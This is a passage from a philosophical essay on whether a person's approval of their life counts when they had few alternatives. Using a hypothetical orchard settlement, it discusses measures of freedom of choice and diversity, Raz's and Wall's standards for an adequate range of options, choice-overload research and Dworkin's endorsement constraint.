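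Everyone still needs some cultural setting that they understand and can take part in. People who have already built their lives in one setting have a further claim against losing it suddenly. Neither claim gives every person a permanent right to the culture of their birth or requires a culture to offer more than one life-path. The case for several life-paths needs a different basis, such as Raz's account of autonomy.

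### When is a possible path an option?

The surviving claim affects how we should think about variety, because a path that is physically possible but has no living practice or shared meaning behind it is barely an option. Suppose Tomas finds the rule of a medieval monastic order in the settlement's library. He could rise at two in the morning, sing psalms alone and give away his possessions, and no law forbids it. But without an abbot, fellow monks or neighbours who understood what he had promised, he would in practice still be an apple picker who had taken up some monastic habits.

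The word "barely" matters because people can revive practices. If thirty settlers joined Tomas and kept to the rule for a generation, their children might grow up with a monastery as a real option. Kymlicka thought weakened cultures could recover their richness under the right conditions. But someone deciding what to do with their life can't rely on thirty companions and a generation of practice, so a chance of reviving a path should count for less than a path people already follow.

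People can also have shared meaning without living practice, or the reverse. The would-be sea captain has the shared meaning but needs a port. Sending the settlement a thousand more novels would help its people imagine other lives but add almost nothing to the lives they could lead. For the reverse case, imagine that a company of foreign actors settles beside the orchards and offers to train anyone who asks. Acting is now feasible, but if the settlers have no idea of theatre and think the actors are liars, hardly any of them will be able to see it as a life they might lead. They would need stories and conversation to make acting intelligible.

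The number of cultures is a poor measure of the number of options. Ten peoples could each keep their own language, flag and festivals while all offering the same few occupations and the same kind of family. Callan observes that Ireland has become far more like England culturally since independence than it ever was under British rule, and that most Irish people don't mind. Ireland is secure as a separate society, but we can't infer from that how many different lives people can lead there. Conversely, one large country with a single language could contain fishing villages, monasteries, orchestras and research hospitals, each with people who practise its way of life and can teach it to newcomers.

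## Can the variety of a person's options be measured?

We could try counting a person's options directly, since we can't measure them by counting cultures. The settlers have one life-path, so by this count anyone with two would have more freedom of choice, and anyone with thirty would have more still. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank option sets this way, even though the method looks crude.

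### Three axioms that lead to counting

Let A ≽ B mean that option set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as option set B. Similarly, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount. The axioms are:

1. *No choice.* All one-option sets are equal: {x} ~ {y}.
2. *Expansion.* Two options are better than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

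Pattanaik and Xu also assume that the ranking is transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

Only counting options satisfies these axioms. If one person can only farm and another can only program websites, their option sets rank equally by the no-choice axiom. If both gain the option of programming databases, their sets still rank equally by independence, so {farming, databases} ~ {websites, databases}. The same holds if we keep adding the same options to both sets, so swapping one option for another never changes a set's rank. A series of swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size rank equally.

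Larger sets always rank higher. By the expansion axiom, {x, y} ranks above {x}. By independence, adding the same further options to both sets preserves this ranking, so a set always ranks above any set with one option fewer.

This proof also shows what is wrong with the result. A person who can choose between farming and programming databases surely has a wider choice than someone choosing between only two kinds of programming. Counting treats them as equal, and would rank the second person higher if that person could also program games. It ignores the fact that how much an option adds depends on what the person could already do. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". In a passage that Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) quotes in *Freedom of choice*, they blamed the independence axiom because it ignores how similar the options are.

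*Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, found that a large majority used rules based on the size of the set when ranking option sets by how much freedom they offer. This is evidence about what people mean by "more freedom", but it doesn't show that a third kind of programming is worth as much to a programmer as the chance to farm.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen objected that we can't judge how much freedom people have without considering what their options are worth to them. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) quotes his 1991 example challenging the no-choice axiom. Suppose you would choose to spend Sunday reading Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. You lose some freedom if someone orders you to read it, and also if they order you to read a film star's reminiscences instead, but Sen thought it absurd to call you equally unfree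 in both cases.

Another of Sen's examples challenges the expansion axiom. If a dealer offers you a car, and then also offers you a similar one with a defective gearbox, you can't do better than before. Sen thought you could reasonably say that the second offer had not improved your opportunities.

Gustafsson replies to the *Cymbeline* example that a person with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is, so two such people can't differ in how much they have. He suggests that Sen means a broader kind of freedom that includes being able to lead the life one would choose. This is a fair defence of the axiom, but it means that a ranking of freedom of choice leaves out much of what matters about people's options. If a second settlement offered only work in a lead mine, its people would have exactly as much freedom of choice as the apple pickers.

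Klemisch-Ahlert shows that we can take the worth of options into account if we drop the no-choice axiom. We give each option a weight and rank sets by their total weight. This answers Sen's objection and still satisfies the other two axioms, but it doesn't solve the problem of similarity. Each option adds its full weight whatever else is in the set, so a tenth kind of programming could add as much as the first.

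She also proposes a measure based on the range of the options. Suppose we could place every occupation on a few numerical scales, such as how much of the work is outdoors and how much is with other people. A new occupation then adds to a person's freedom only if it lies outside the region that the existing ones enclose. Near-duplicates therefore add little or nothing, but the measure also ignores distinct occupations inside the region. On a single scale from solitary to sociable work, someone who could be a hermit or a nightclub host would gain no freedom from also being able to teach.

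### Counting features instead of options

In *A Theory of Diversity*, the economists Nehring and Puppe (2002) measure variety by counting distinct features rather than options. They developed the measure partly for deciding which species to conserve. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so the feature "mammal" counts only once in a world with both. Sharks would add a new feature, "fish".

Each feature f has a weight λ(f), which can't be negative. The diversity of a set S is the sum of the weights of all the features that at least one member has:

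v(S) = Σ λ(f), for every feature f that some member of S has.

To apply this to occupations, suppose that farming and fishing are both outdoor work, a feature that weighs 2, and that each has features of its own that together weigh 1. Suppose that programming specialities are all abstract work, which also weighs 2, but that each has features of its own that together weigh only 0.2.

| Option set | Calculation | Diversity |
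|---|---|---|
| Two programming specialities | 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Farming and fishing | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| Farming and one speciality | 2 + 1 + 2 + 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Sixteen specialities | 2 + (16 × 0.2) | 5.2 |

A choice between farming and one programming speciality scores more than twice as high as a choice between two programming specialities, although both sets contain two options. A programmer who couldn't farm would need sixteen specialities to choose from to match the first score.

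The independence axiom fails here, as it should. Fishing alone scores 3 and one programming speciality alone scores 2.2, but adding farming to each raises the fishing set to 4 and the programming set to 5.2. The programming set gains more because programming has nothing in common with farming. In general, the more a set already contains, the less a new option can add to it.

However, this does not measure how much choice a person has. Farming alone scores 3 and two programming specialities score 2.4, even though a person who can only farm has no choice of occupation. Anyone who uses the measure to assess people's options must therefore check separately that each person has more than one.

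### Who decides the weights?

The figure of sixteen specialities depends on the weights. Suppose a cryptographer insists that her work has very little in common with designing games, and that each speciality's own features should weigh 1. Farming and one speciality would then score 6, and four specialities would be enough to match them. We could agree on every fact about cryptography and game design and still disagree about which weight is right, because the weights express how much the differences matter.

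*Diversity*, a later chapter by Nehring and Puppe, defines a feature's weight as the value of having that feature present, so the definition includes a value judgement. Choosing which features to list requires judgement too. For example, one feature of fishing is that it is likely to drown people. If that feature had a positive weight, adding dangerous jobs would make an option set look better. Gustafsson argues that bad features can't plausibly contribute to any valuable kind of diversity. If he is right, measuring the variety that matters requires some idea of which features are good, as does deciding which options are valuable.

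Measuring variety is also difficult in practice, because any group of options might share a feature that no other option has, and twenty occupations form 1,048,575 groups. Nehring and Puppe therefore ask when it is enough to compare the options in pairs, which would take at most 380 judgements. Pairs are enough if the features form a hierarchy, as in biological classification, but they are not enough for every set of features.

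Comparing options only in pairs can miss a difference in variety. Suppose a group of options scores 1 for each distinct feature found in it. A shepherd works outdoors and with animals, a vet works with animals and in medicine, and a mountain-rescue doctor works in medicine and outdoors. Together, these jobs have three features, so they score 3. Three jobs that are all outdoors, each with one further feature that the others lack, score 4. Yet in both groups every job has two features and any two jobs share exactly one, so the groups look equally varied when their jobs are compared in pairs.

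The variety of a person's options also differs from the variety of lives that people around them actually lead, which was Humboldt's main concern. Economists and biologists measure this second kind of variety with indices that depend on how many people or animals there are of each type. A town where 60 percent of people farm, 30 percent fish and 10 percent teach has more occupations than one where half farm and half fish, but people in the second town are spread more evenly across its occupations.

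One common index, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives the first town 2.17 "effective" occupations and the second 2. Another, 1 divided by the largest share, reverses the ranking, giving the first town 1.67 and the second 2. Both belong to a family of indices that differ in how much weight they give to evenness. Nehring and Puppe point out that nobody has convincingly explained what should determine that weight.

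### Is it good to have more options, whatever they are?

Sen's objection assumes that freedom matters because of the particular things people can do with it. The political philosopher Ian Carter argued in 1999 that freedom is also valuable apart from any particular option. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, sets out Carter's reasons. A newly released prisoner may be delighted to be free without having anything specific in mind to do. Freedom also resembles money, which is worth having before we know what we will spend it on, because our goals may change in ways we can't foresee. Carter adds that liberals who want the state to be neutral can't let officials decide which freedoms are valuable. He also thinks that autonomy includes taking risks, compromising and admitting mistakes, which people can do in pursuing almost any aim.

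The comparison with money is persuasive, but it favours variety over the number of options. A young woman who doesn't know what she will want at forty has more use for a choice between farming and one programming speciality than for a choice among sixteen programming specialities, since she would dislike all sixteen if she came to dislike abstract work. We can value her options without knowing which she will take, but we still need some idea of how people's wants tend to differ.

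Carter's own measure depends on how many actions a person can perform and how far those actions' effects extend through space and time. If clapping your hands would set off an avalanche and clapping mine would not, your clap counts for more. Cote objects that this measure doesn't capture the link between freedom and diverse options. This seems right, since the reach of an action's effects has little to do with how much the action differs from the person's other options.

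*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino 2014) describes a case that appears to support Carter. Vasilij and Rose are happy, committed Communists in the 1970s. Rose lives in New York and could have done many other things, whereas Vasilij lives in Moscow, where Communism is his only option. Many people would say that Rose's life is better, even if none of her other options was worth anything. But Vasilij lives under a dictatorship, and we may be reacting to that rather than to his lack of options. The judgement is much less clear for Marta, whose options are limited only by distance.

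Pellegrino thinks Carter is wrong, because if every additional option has some value just because it is an option, a large enough collection of worthless options is better than a small set that includes a good life. He calls this the "Liberal Repugnant Conclusion". A defender of Carter could avoid it by saying that each additional option adds less value than the last and that the total never exceeds a certain limit. On that view, a million ways of splitting pebbles might be worth less than one good career. But the defender would then have to give up the idea that more freedom always brings a proportionate gain in value.

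Pellegrino's alternative is that freedom allows other things in a life to have their full value, without adding value of its own. Similarly, alternatives might be a condition of Marta's approval carrying full weight, even if they don't make her life better in themselves. If so, she needs enough of them, but a higher total beyond that point would make no difference.

### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no *intrinsic* value, meaning value for its own sake. If it did, he thinks, five conditions would hold:

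1. If it is rational to prefer x to y, and also rational to prefer y to x, then having both options is better than having only x.
2. New options don't improve a person's freedom of choice if the person already has an option that any rational person would prefer to all of them.
3. New options never make a person's freedom of choice worse.
4. No one-option set offers better freedom of choice than another.
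5. The relation "at least as good as" is transitive.

These conditions contradict one another in simple cases. Suppose you can buy insurance, go without it, or get it for free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy insurance, but they would all prefer to get it for free.

If a person's only option is free insurance, adding the two worse options, buying insurance and going without, would neither improve their freedom of choice (condition 2) nor reduce it (condition 3). Having only free insurance therefore offers as much freedom of choice as having all three options. Having all three offers at least as much as choosing between buying and going without (condition 3), which offers more than being forced to buy (condition 1). By transitivity, having only free insurance offers more freedom of choice than being forced to buy it. But condition 4 rules this out, because neither person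 has any choice.

Gustafsson concludes that we should reject condition 1 and accept that choice is valuable only for what it leads to. Hurka would reject condition 2 instead, because he values the ability to turn down even inferior options. Gustafsson replies with the case of an employee whose boss offers her a long list of lower salaries. It is hard to believe that she gains anything by refusing them.

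Another response is that the value of choice has two parts. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who proved a similar theorem in 1982, distinguished between catering for many reasonable preferences and giving people significant decisions. Free insurance serves everyone's preferences better than insurance they must pay for, so condition 4 fails for the first good. Free insurance also makes the decision trivial, so condition 3 fails for the second. Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns once we combine the two goods into an overall value. But if neither good satisfies all five conditions, we have little reason to expect their combination to do so.

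The paradox also requires an option that every rational person would prefer to the others. Free insurance is such an option, but a choice between becoming a nun and becoming a mother doesn't include one. If Raz is right that many good lives are incommensurable, people can often compare sets of life-paths without reaching the contradiction.

Even if Gustafsson is right, approval might still require alternatives. Having alternatives can make approval better evidence, and he doesn't deny that choice has instrumental benefits like this. The authority of consent may also depend on having alternatives, even if they have no value for their own sake.

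### What a measure can settle

Once people agree on the features and their weights, Nehring and Puppe's method lets them compare the variety of any two option sets. With the weights above, the settlers' farming scores 3. A fishing boat would raise this to 4, while training in one programming speciality would raise it to 5.2. A council that cared only about variety and could afford only one of them would therefore choose the training.

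People can often agree on a ranking even if they disagree about the weights. A set that contains everything in another set never scores lower, whatever the weights are. Farming and one speciality also score higher than two specialities unless the second speciality's own features outweigh everything that farming adds. The cryptographer who raised that weight from 0.2 to 1 would still accept this ranking, because farming adds 3.

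But the council cannot use a formula to decide which features to include or what score is high enough. If the council multiplied every weight by ten, farming and one speciality would score 52 instead of 5.2, but nobody would have gained an option. To decide whether 5.2 is enough for the settlers' approval to count in full, the council would need to know why people need a range of options.

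## How many options, and of what kinds, are enough?

The settlement's council could work out how much variety a fishing boat would add but still not know when it had added enough. Raz called it "an enormously difficult problem" to say how much control over their lives people need for autonomy, and offered only a general test. Other philosophers have looked at the decisions that matter most in any life, or at what a particular person needs to continue the life they already lead.

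### Exercising human capacities

Raz thought all people have innate drives to move around, exercise their bodies, stimulate their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds, and he based his test on these drives. A person has an adequate range if their options let them keep up activities throughout life that together exercise all the capacities behind these drives, and also let them decline to develop any of these capacities. Culture shapes the drives, so the activities differ from place to place. A girl who loves to move might become a dancer in one society and a herder in another.

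Marta seems to do well on the first half of this test, because orchard work, singing, family life and the library together engage every drive he names. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall raises a similar problem about the Old Order Amish, a Christian community that keeps its distance from modern society. Amish life gives people plenty of ways to use their bodies, senses, affections and minds, yet Wall presumes it does not offer them an adequate range of options. He grants that a longer list of drives might give better verdicts, but he doubts that anyone could complete the list in a way that gives them.

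The second half of the test may be more demanding than Wall's objection suggests. A settler who hates physical work and wants a life of study cannot have one, because everyone works in the orchards. If declining to develop a capacity means being able to build a life without it, the settlement fails the test, and the Amish may fail too, depending on how far their members can specialise. But even on this reading, a society might pass by offering only a few life-paths, some bookish and some physical.

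Wall also objects that the test concerns drives everyone shares, although these take different forms in different people. Two sisters may both need to occupy their minds, one with numbers and one with other people's troubles. A town that offers only bookkeeping gives both mental work but suits only one. Raz wrote at one point that autonomous people need options for developing all *their* abilities, which may include individual talents. If so, nobody can apply the test to a society as a whole without first asking how each member is doing.

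Wall adds that self-development and autonomy do not always occur together. A gifted violinist who decides to run a bar may leave most of her talent unused and still lead her life on her own terms. Self-development without autonomy also seems possible, since a strict father could make his son practise music, wrestling and mathematics until the boy had developed every capacity on Raz's list.

### Real choice in the areas that matter most

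A different standard requires choice about particular matters. Charles Taylor described this as choice in "the basic issues of life", and Jeremy Waldron listed areas that liberals have come to regard as especially important, including occupation, intimate relations, the public expression of opinions, the choice of associates, and taking part in politics and self-governing groups such as trade unions. Many people would add religious belief. Wall calls this the *basic options* proposal. Under this proposal, a society must identify the key areas and ensure that everyone has a significant number and variety of options in each, drawn from practices that people there find meaningful.

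By this standard the settlement clearly fails in work, religion and family life, and the council could discover this without studying each settler's talents.

Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1986) helps explain why these areas matter more than others. A diner usually wants to choose from the menu because his choice is a good predictor of what he will enjoy. If the cuisine is unfamiliar, a friend who knows it may predict better, and the diner has a reason to let the friend order. But a husband wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even if she would choose a better one, because the present then expresses his feelings and thoughts about the occasion. Scanlon calls this *demonstrative* value. Choice also has *symbolic* value where people normally decide for themselves, since taking a decision away from someone can imply that they are not competent to make it.

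Scanlon says he wants his own taste and judgement to shape the furniture in his apartment, and feels this even more strongly about his career and how to live. A careers adviser with a perfect record could therefore replace only part of the value of choosing an occupation. Individuals disagree about how much particular choices matter, but Scanlon points out that arguments about institutions must rely on rough, widely shared valuations. People generally accept that choosing whom one lives with is very important and choosing what other people wear is much less so. A list of basic areas can be a fair starting point in the same way, even if a few people would write a different one.

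People can have options in every area on a list and still lack choice if the options come in bundles. Suppose two more villages grow up near the settlement. In one, people fish, follow a second faith and raise children communally. In the other, they mine, follow a third faith and live in clans. Anyone may move, but each village accepts only people who adopt its whole way of life. A young settler now has three occupations, three faiths and three forms of family to choose from, but only three of the 27 possible combinations are available. In *Do we have too much choice*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt makes the underlying point that a woman who can have a family, a career or both has more choice than a woman who must pick one. The basic options proposal therefore needs to require also that choosing in one area leaves people with real choices in the others.

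### What people need to carry on

Wall's main objection to the basic options proposal is that it ignores the lives people have already built. He imagines a man who has organised his life around family farming. If market pressures drive small farms out of business, the man may still have dozens of jobs to choose from, so his range of options would still be adequate under the proposal. But a warehouse job wouldn't let him continue the life he has built. Farming is a vital option for him, and Wall thinks that in some cases a person who loses such an option no longer has an adequate range.

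The speed of change therefore matters as well as its direction. Suppose a region has 40 occupations, and over ten years it loses 20 of them and gains 25 new ones. Its people end up with 45 occupations, but everyone who had built a life on one of the lost occupations has lost a vital option. Had the change taken fifty years, most of these people could have finished their working lives, and the old trades would have ended because young people stopped entering them. Wall concludes that too much rapid change undermines people's ability to direct their own lives.

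He doesn't think the answer is to stop change, because people also need to be able to reconsider their plans and discover new ways of living. These needs conflict. A government that keeps every family farm in business may leave no land for young people who want to plant forests or build a town.

Vital options can't be the whole standard, because Marta has everything she needs to carry on with her life. Strictly, Wall's definition covers only lives that people have *chosen*, and she never chose hers, but that seems too narrow. Closing the orchards would take as much from Marta as Wall's farmer would lose if he had inherited his farm at eighteen without considering anything else. We should protect the lives people have built whether or not they chose them. But people also need alternatives, since a society could guarantee that everyone may continue the life they were born into and still give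 nobody a choice.

### The best range, and who has to provide it

Wall thinks it is a mistake to aim only for an adequate range. Suppose Henry already has enough options for autonomy, and we could give him another that would engage his interest without tempting him away from his plans. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to provide it. Wall therefore asks which range would be *best* for a person. The best range need not be the largest, because binding commitments can be valuable and some temptations do harm. There may also be a point beyond which more autonomy would do a person no good.

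A person's best range of options is hard to identify because it depends on what will engage them at forty as well as at twenty, and on how much they will have invested in their projects by then. We have to rely on rough judgements, though Wall says that someone who knew everything, including how the person's life would have gone under other conditions, could perhaps work it out.

Henry's best range may also be expensive for his neighbours, so Wall's distinction between an interest in an option and a claim to it matters here. The farmer has an interest in continuing to farm. He has a claim only if this interest is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on other people, such as paying higher prices or taxes. Wall offers no method for weighing interests against each other, but he suggests that a claim is stronger if switching to something else would be difficult and costly for the person,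 and if many people share the interest. A farmer of fifty-five would then have a stronger claim than a farmhand of twenty, and ten thousand farmers would have a stronger claim than one.

Wall shows that people can have every option to which they have a fair claim and still lack an adequate range. Prisoners serving long and just sentences, for example, may have all the options they are entitled to, but their range is plainly not adequate for autonomy. Similarly, a society may be justified in letting family farms disappear because cheap food matters more. Wall thinks it should then admit that it has put economic benefits ahead of some members' autonomy, and not tell the farmers that they still have all the options they need. He also warns against assuming that efficiency always takes priority, because an interest in a vital option is sometimes strong enough to create a claim.

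Since vital options differ from person to person and often conflict, Wall suspects that no modern society could give all its members an adequate range. This follows only if an adequate range must include people's vital options. Someone who prefers the basic options standard could say that the farmer still has an adequate range but has suffered a serious loss of another kind. The disagreement is partly about words, but Wall's wording makes the loss harder to overlook.

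The two standards also have different implications for approval. Suppose the farmer loses his farm, finds work in a warehouse and, after some years, still approves of the economy that closed the farm. He has lost a vital option, but his approval seems to count for at least as much as anyone's, because he has known two lives and has more reason than most people to object. Marta still has her orchards but has no alternative, and her approval is in doubt. Losing a vital option can greatly damage someone's autonomy without making their approval less informative or less their own. Whether approval counts seems to depend more on having had a real choice in the basic areas.

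### Is there a point of sufficiency?

Many philosophers who write about options believe there is a level beyond which more choice matters little. Schmidt calls this the Sufficiency View and places the level not far above what well-off people in rich liberal countries have now. On the strongest version, a society above that level has a reason to reduce choice. On the weakest, it still has some reason to expand choice, but hardly any when doing so would mean giving up something else of value.

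Schmidt rejects all these versions. Like Carter, he stresses that people's goals change unpredictably. He adds that people need to explore before they commit, and that they learn from other people's experiments in living. He sees no natural point at which these reasons stop applying. He also points out that a typical northern European in 1982 might well have thought that people already had enough choice. But income per person was 40 to 45 percent lower than today, and people were much less accepting of same-sex relationships and of departures from traditional gender roles. Hardly anyone now believes that society should have stopped expanding people's options at that point.

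This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that people have enough choice to live well. But it doesn't show that people's approval of their lives in 1982 was defective because they lacked options that came later. A Danish nurse who could have been a teacher, a farmer or a bank clerk, and who approved of her life, was in a very different position from Marta, even if her granddaughter has more to choose from. A gay man who could not live openly with his partner had much better reason to call his options inadequate, because he lacked a real choice in one of the basic areas. People may therefore have enough choice for their approval to carry weight even when much more choice would still be good for them.

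The political philosopher Liam Shields has a more flexible idea of sufficiency. Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, explains that for Shields a threshold marks a shift in the rate at which our reasons to promote autonomy change, though those reasons need not disappear above it. This idea suits approval. If the settlement gained a second life-path, Marta could turn down the orchards for the first time. A fortieth path would add something, perhaps a better fit for a few people, but it would hardly change what we could infer from her staying.

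Shields thinks that if we drop the threshold and simply give priority to whoever has least autonomy, we need a way to measure autonomy finely at every level, and he doubts that one exists. Not needing such a measure is a real advantage of thresholds, since measures of diversity depend so much on disputed weights. Mills replies that if autonomy is part of wellbeing, a theory of wellbeing could supply the measure. But to develop that theory, we would have to work out how much each gain in autonomy adds to a person's wellbeing, which seems no easier.

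Shields's own threshold is mainly about deliberation. He argues that justice requires everyone to be well informed, able to give reasons for their views, and disposed to exchange reasons in public deliberation. Although he also mentions the scope of people's decisions, these requirements don't guarantee people a choice of life-paths. The settlement might satisfy all of them if it had a better library and a weekly debate.

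Mills's main objection applies directly to the settlement. He imagines sitting down to write an article when the light bulb breaks. Nobody has coerced or tricked him, but he can't do what he autonomously decided to do. Mills calls this *frustration* and thinks Shields neglects it by concentrating on threats from other people. Shields could answer that his principle rests on an interest in freedom, which only other people can threaten. Mills suggests that the principle then has the wrong foundation, because we need an account of autonomy to determine which freedoms matter. Mills seems to be right about Tomas, who could debate the merits of medicine every week for forty years without ever becoming a doctor.

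If we set the threshold by options instead, no single number will work. Three new occupations would do little for Tomas if none of them appealed to him. They would do more for Marta's approval, even if she never seriously considered one, because she would now be staying in the orchards when she could leave. A reasonable minimum is that in each basic area a person has some alternative that they understand, could afford to take up and could see the point of choosing. This is vague, but a council could use it to recognise that the settlement falls short.

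### Can there be too many options?

Gerald Dworkin's 1982 article *Is more choice better than less* challenged the idea that more options can only help. If that idea were true, a council could avoid asking how many options are enough and add as many as it could afford. The usual argument for it, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarises it, is that nobody has to take an extra option, so adding one benefits the people who want it and leaves everyone else no worse off.

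Dworkin's examples show that a new option can change a person's situation even if they ignore it. In one example, before prenatal tests existed, having a child with Down's syndrome was something that happened to parents. According to Pomona College, it is now more a matter of choice where parents can take a test and legally end the pregnancy. Parents who decline the test can't return to the earlier situation, because other people can now hold them responsible for declining. Dworkin also discusses the time and effort that decisions take and the pressure people may face to choose as others expect.

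Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, applies this reasoning to a much graver option. He argues that if the law allowed assisted suicide, some patients who would otherwise have preferred to live might request it, for instance because they think too little of themselves or doubt their own judgement. He concludes that the law should not allow it, even though other patients would then endure unbearable suffering. Many people would weigh these harms differently. His argument concerns one dangerous and irreversible option, so it gives no reason to limit how many occupations or faiths people can choose from.

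The burden of responsibility is more relevant to the settlement. If a ship began to visit every spring, Marta would have to decide whether to leave, and her children might one day blame her for staying. She could reasonably wish the ship had never come. But staying would then be a decision about how to live for the first time, and people can't have the authority that comes from choosing a life without becoming answerable for the choice.

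### The jam experiment and what came after

Dworkin argued from examples, but many people now believe that experiments have proved him right, largely because of a 2000 study by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting booth at Draeger's, an upmarket grocery store that stocked 348 kinds of jam. The booth sometimes displayed 24 varieties and sometimes six. According to PPC Land's *The science of too many choices*, about 60 percent of shoppers stopped when there were 24 and about 40 percent when there were six. But strategy+business reports that only 3 percent of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30 percent of those who stopped at the small one.

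On these figures, if 1,000 shoppers passed each display, 600 would visit the large one and 18 would buy, while 400 would visit the small one and 120 would buy. Shoppers were therefore more than six times as likely to buy when the display had fewer jams.

Later experiments did not show a general effect of this kind. In *Can there ever be too many options*, Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder (2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero, but the results varied widely. Extra options made things worse in some experiments and better in others. They found several conditions that might matter but none that was sufficient to produce overload.

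In another meta-analysis, *Choice overload* (2014), Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman identified four factors that explain the variation: how difficult the task is (for instance, because time is short), how complex the set of options is (for instance, because no option stands out as best), how unsure people are of their own preferences, and whether they have to choose something or are only browsing. The two meta-analyses are compatible, since an effect that appears in some circumstances and reverses in others can average out to zero. Together they undermine the popular claim that more choice generally makes people worse off, but not the claim that it sometimes does.

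### From jam to life-paths

These experiments are about small purchases and similar decisions. Even in the further experiments that Scheibehenne's team ran to find the conditions that produce overload, the 598 participants chose restaurants, charities and music downloads (Jarrett, 2009, *Is less always more*). Choosing a life-path differs from such choices in several ways.

A shopper who leaves without jam has lost very little and can come back tomorrow. An eighteen-year-old who puts off choosing an occupation for a year may be using the time well, because she might spend forty years in whatever she chooses. Schmidt points out that even a slightly better career can justify a long and stressful search. Researchers who count delay as a bad outcome would misjudge her decision.

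Choosing a jam also has mostly what Scanlon calls predictive value. If a shopper is overwhelmed, a grocer who knows her taste can pick a jar for her with little loss. But someone who lets an official pick her occupation or her husband loses the chance to express her own judgement in one of the main decisions of her life. So the finding that people handle a large display badly is weak evidence about whether they would be better off with fewer lives to choose from.

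Overload may still affect choices of life-path, however. Young people are often unsure what they want, occupations differ in many ways, and if many good lives are incommensurable, as Raz thought, no option stands out. Chernev and colleagues found overload in similar circumstances. If it does affect these choices, closing some life-paths is a poor remedy, because those may be the ones that suit somebody best. Apprenticeships, advice and the chance to change course would make the decision easier without taking options away. Schmidt adds that being able to ask an expert for a shortlist is a further option.

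Schmidt cites some evidence about whole lives, from a study of 56 countries by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues. They concluded that how much free choice a society allows has a major effect on happiness. But they measured choice by asking people how much free choice and control they felt they had. Marta might well report having plenty, so we can't learn from the study how many life-paths people need.

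The jam experiment compared six options with 24, but the settlers have only one, so an experiment with chocolates comes closer to their position. Forbes' *I'm Pro-Choice* (2005) reports that participants who ate a chocolate the experimenter had selected were much less satisfied than those who ate one they had picked. Chocolates are as poor a guide to life-paths as jam is, but this experiment at least compared having no choice with having some. None of this research gives a council that is deciding whether to add a second or third way of life reason to fear overwhelming its people.

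## Does approval count when it was shaped by a lack of options?

Suppose that Marta's neighbour Ines, unlike Marta, talked herself into loving the orchards because she had nothing else to do. At fifteen Ines wanted to go to sea, but no ship ever came, and over the years she began to tell people that sailors lead lonely, shallow lives. At forty she sincerely approves of the settlement and says she would stay even if a ship docked tomorrow. She is one of the 9,600. The lack of alternatives has limited both women's lives, but it has also changed what Ines thinks of hers.

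### Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in his Tanner Lectures, *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), and again in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), that nothing improves a person's life unless the person endorses it. This is the *endorsement constraint*. Suppose someone forces a misanthrope to spend every evening with friends whose company he thinks pointless. Dworkin thought these friendships do nothing for the misanthrope's life until he values them. On another view, they already do him some good, and would do him more if he valued them.

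He reasoned that living well is a kind of performance. Everyone faces the challenge of making something of their life, and a life is good because of how the person meets that challenge. If someone else moves a dancer's arms into a better position, her dancing has not improved. The constraint therefore counts against *critical paternalism*, which forces people into a better life than the one they believe in. It allows *volitional paternalism*, which forces people to serve an aim they already have, as when the law requires people who want to avoid injury to wear seat belts.

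A paternalist might try to get round the constraint by forcing a change on people and then getting them to endorse it. Dworkin accepted that later endorsement sometimes counts. Parents who make a child practise the piano may improve her life if she comes to agree that they did. But the compulsion must be brief and must leave her free to live differently if she never agrees. Her endorsement also doesn't count if others secured it by weakening her ability to reflect, for instance through hypnosis or threats. Dworkin also objected to educating people so that they never think of worse options. He thought that living well includes judging how to live, and that people don't judge better when someone else has removed some of the options in advance.

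Dworkin's proviso is about what people do to one another's judgement, so it doesn't clearly cover Ines. Nobody hid anything from her. The sea was too far away to reach, and she stopped taking it seriously on her own. The proviso would apply if the settlement's founders had burned every book about the sea to stop children growing restless. In that case, her contentment would not show that the founders had improved her life.

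*Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994) calls Dworkin's limits on later endorsement arbitrary. It also objects that he focuses too much on profound convictions, since people hold many of their convictions without much reflection and the law inevitably helps to shape them. That influence is a good reason not to require approval that no institution has shaped. Every school leaves most ways of life out of its lessons, but the proviso can still rule out omitting seafaring so that nobody will want to go to sea, which is different from omitting it for lack of time.

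### Wilkinson's objections

In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, Wilkinson (2003) rejects the constraint altogether. He argues that, for some important mistakes, the constraint is either implausible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. Suppose, for example, that a settler thinks his friendships are worthless because he wrongly believes that his friends inform on him to the council. They nurse him through an illness and talk him out of despair. It is hard to believe that the friendships did nothing for his life just because he had his facts wrong.

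Dworkin could reply that the constraint protects only basic convictions, those that would survive any correction of the person's factual beliefs (a distinction Wilkinson takes from Amartya Sen). But most of what people think about how to live depends partly on facts, so a paternalist would then be free to override most of it.

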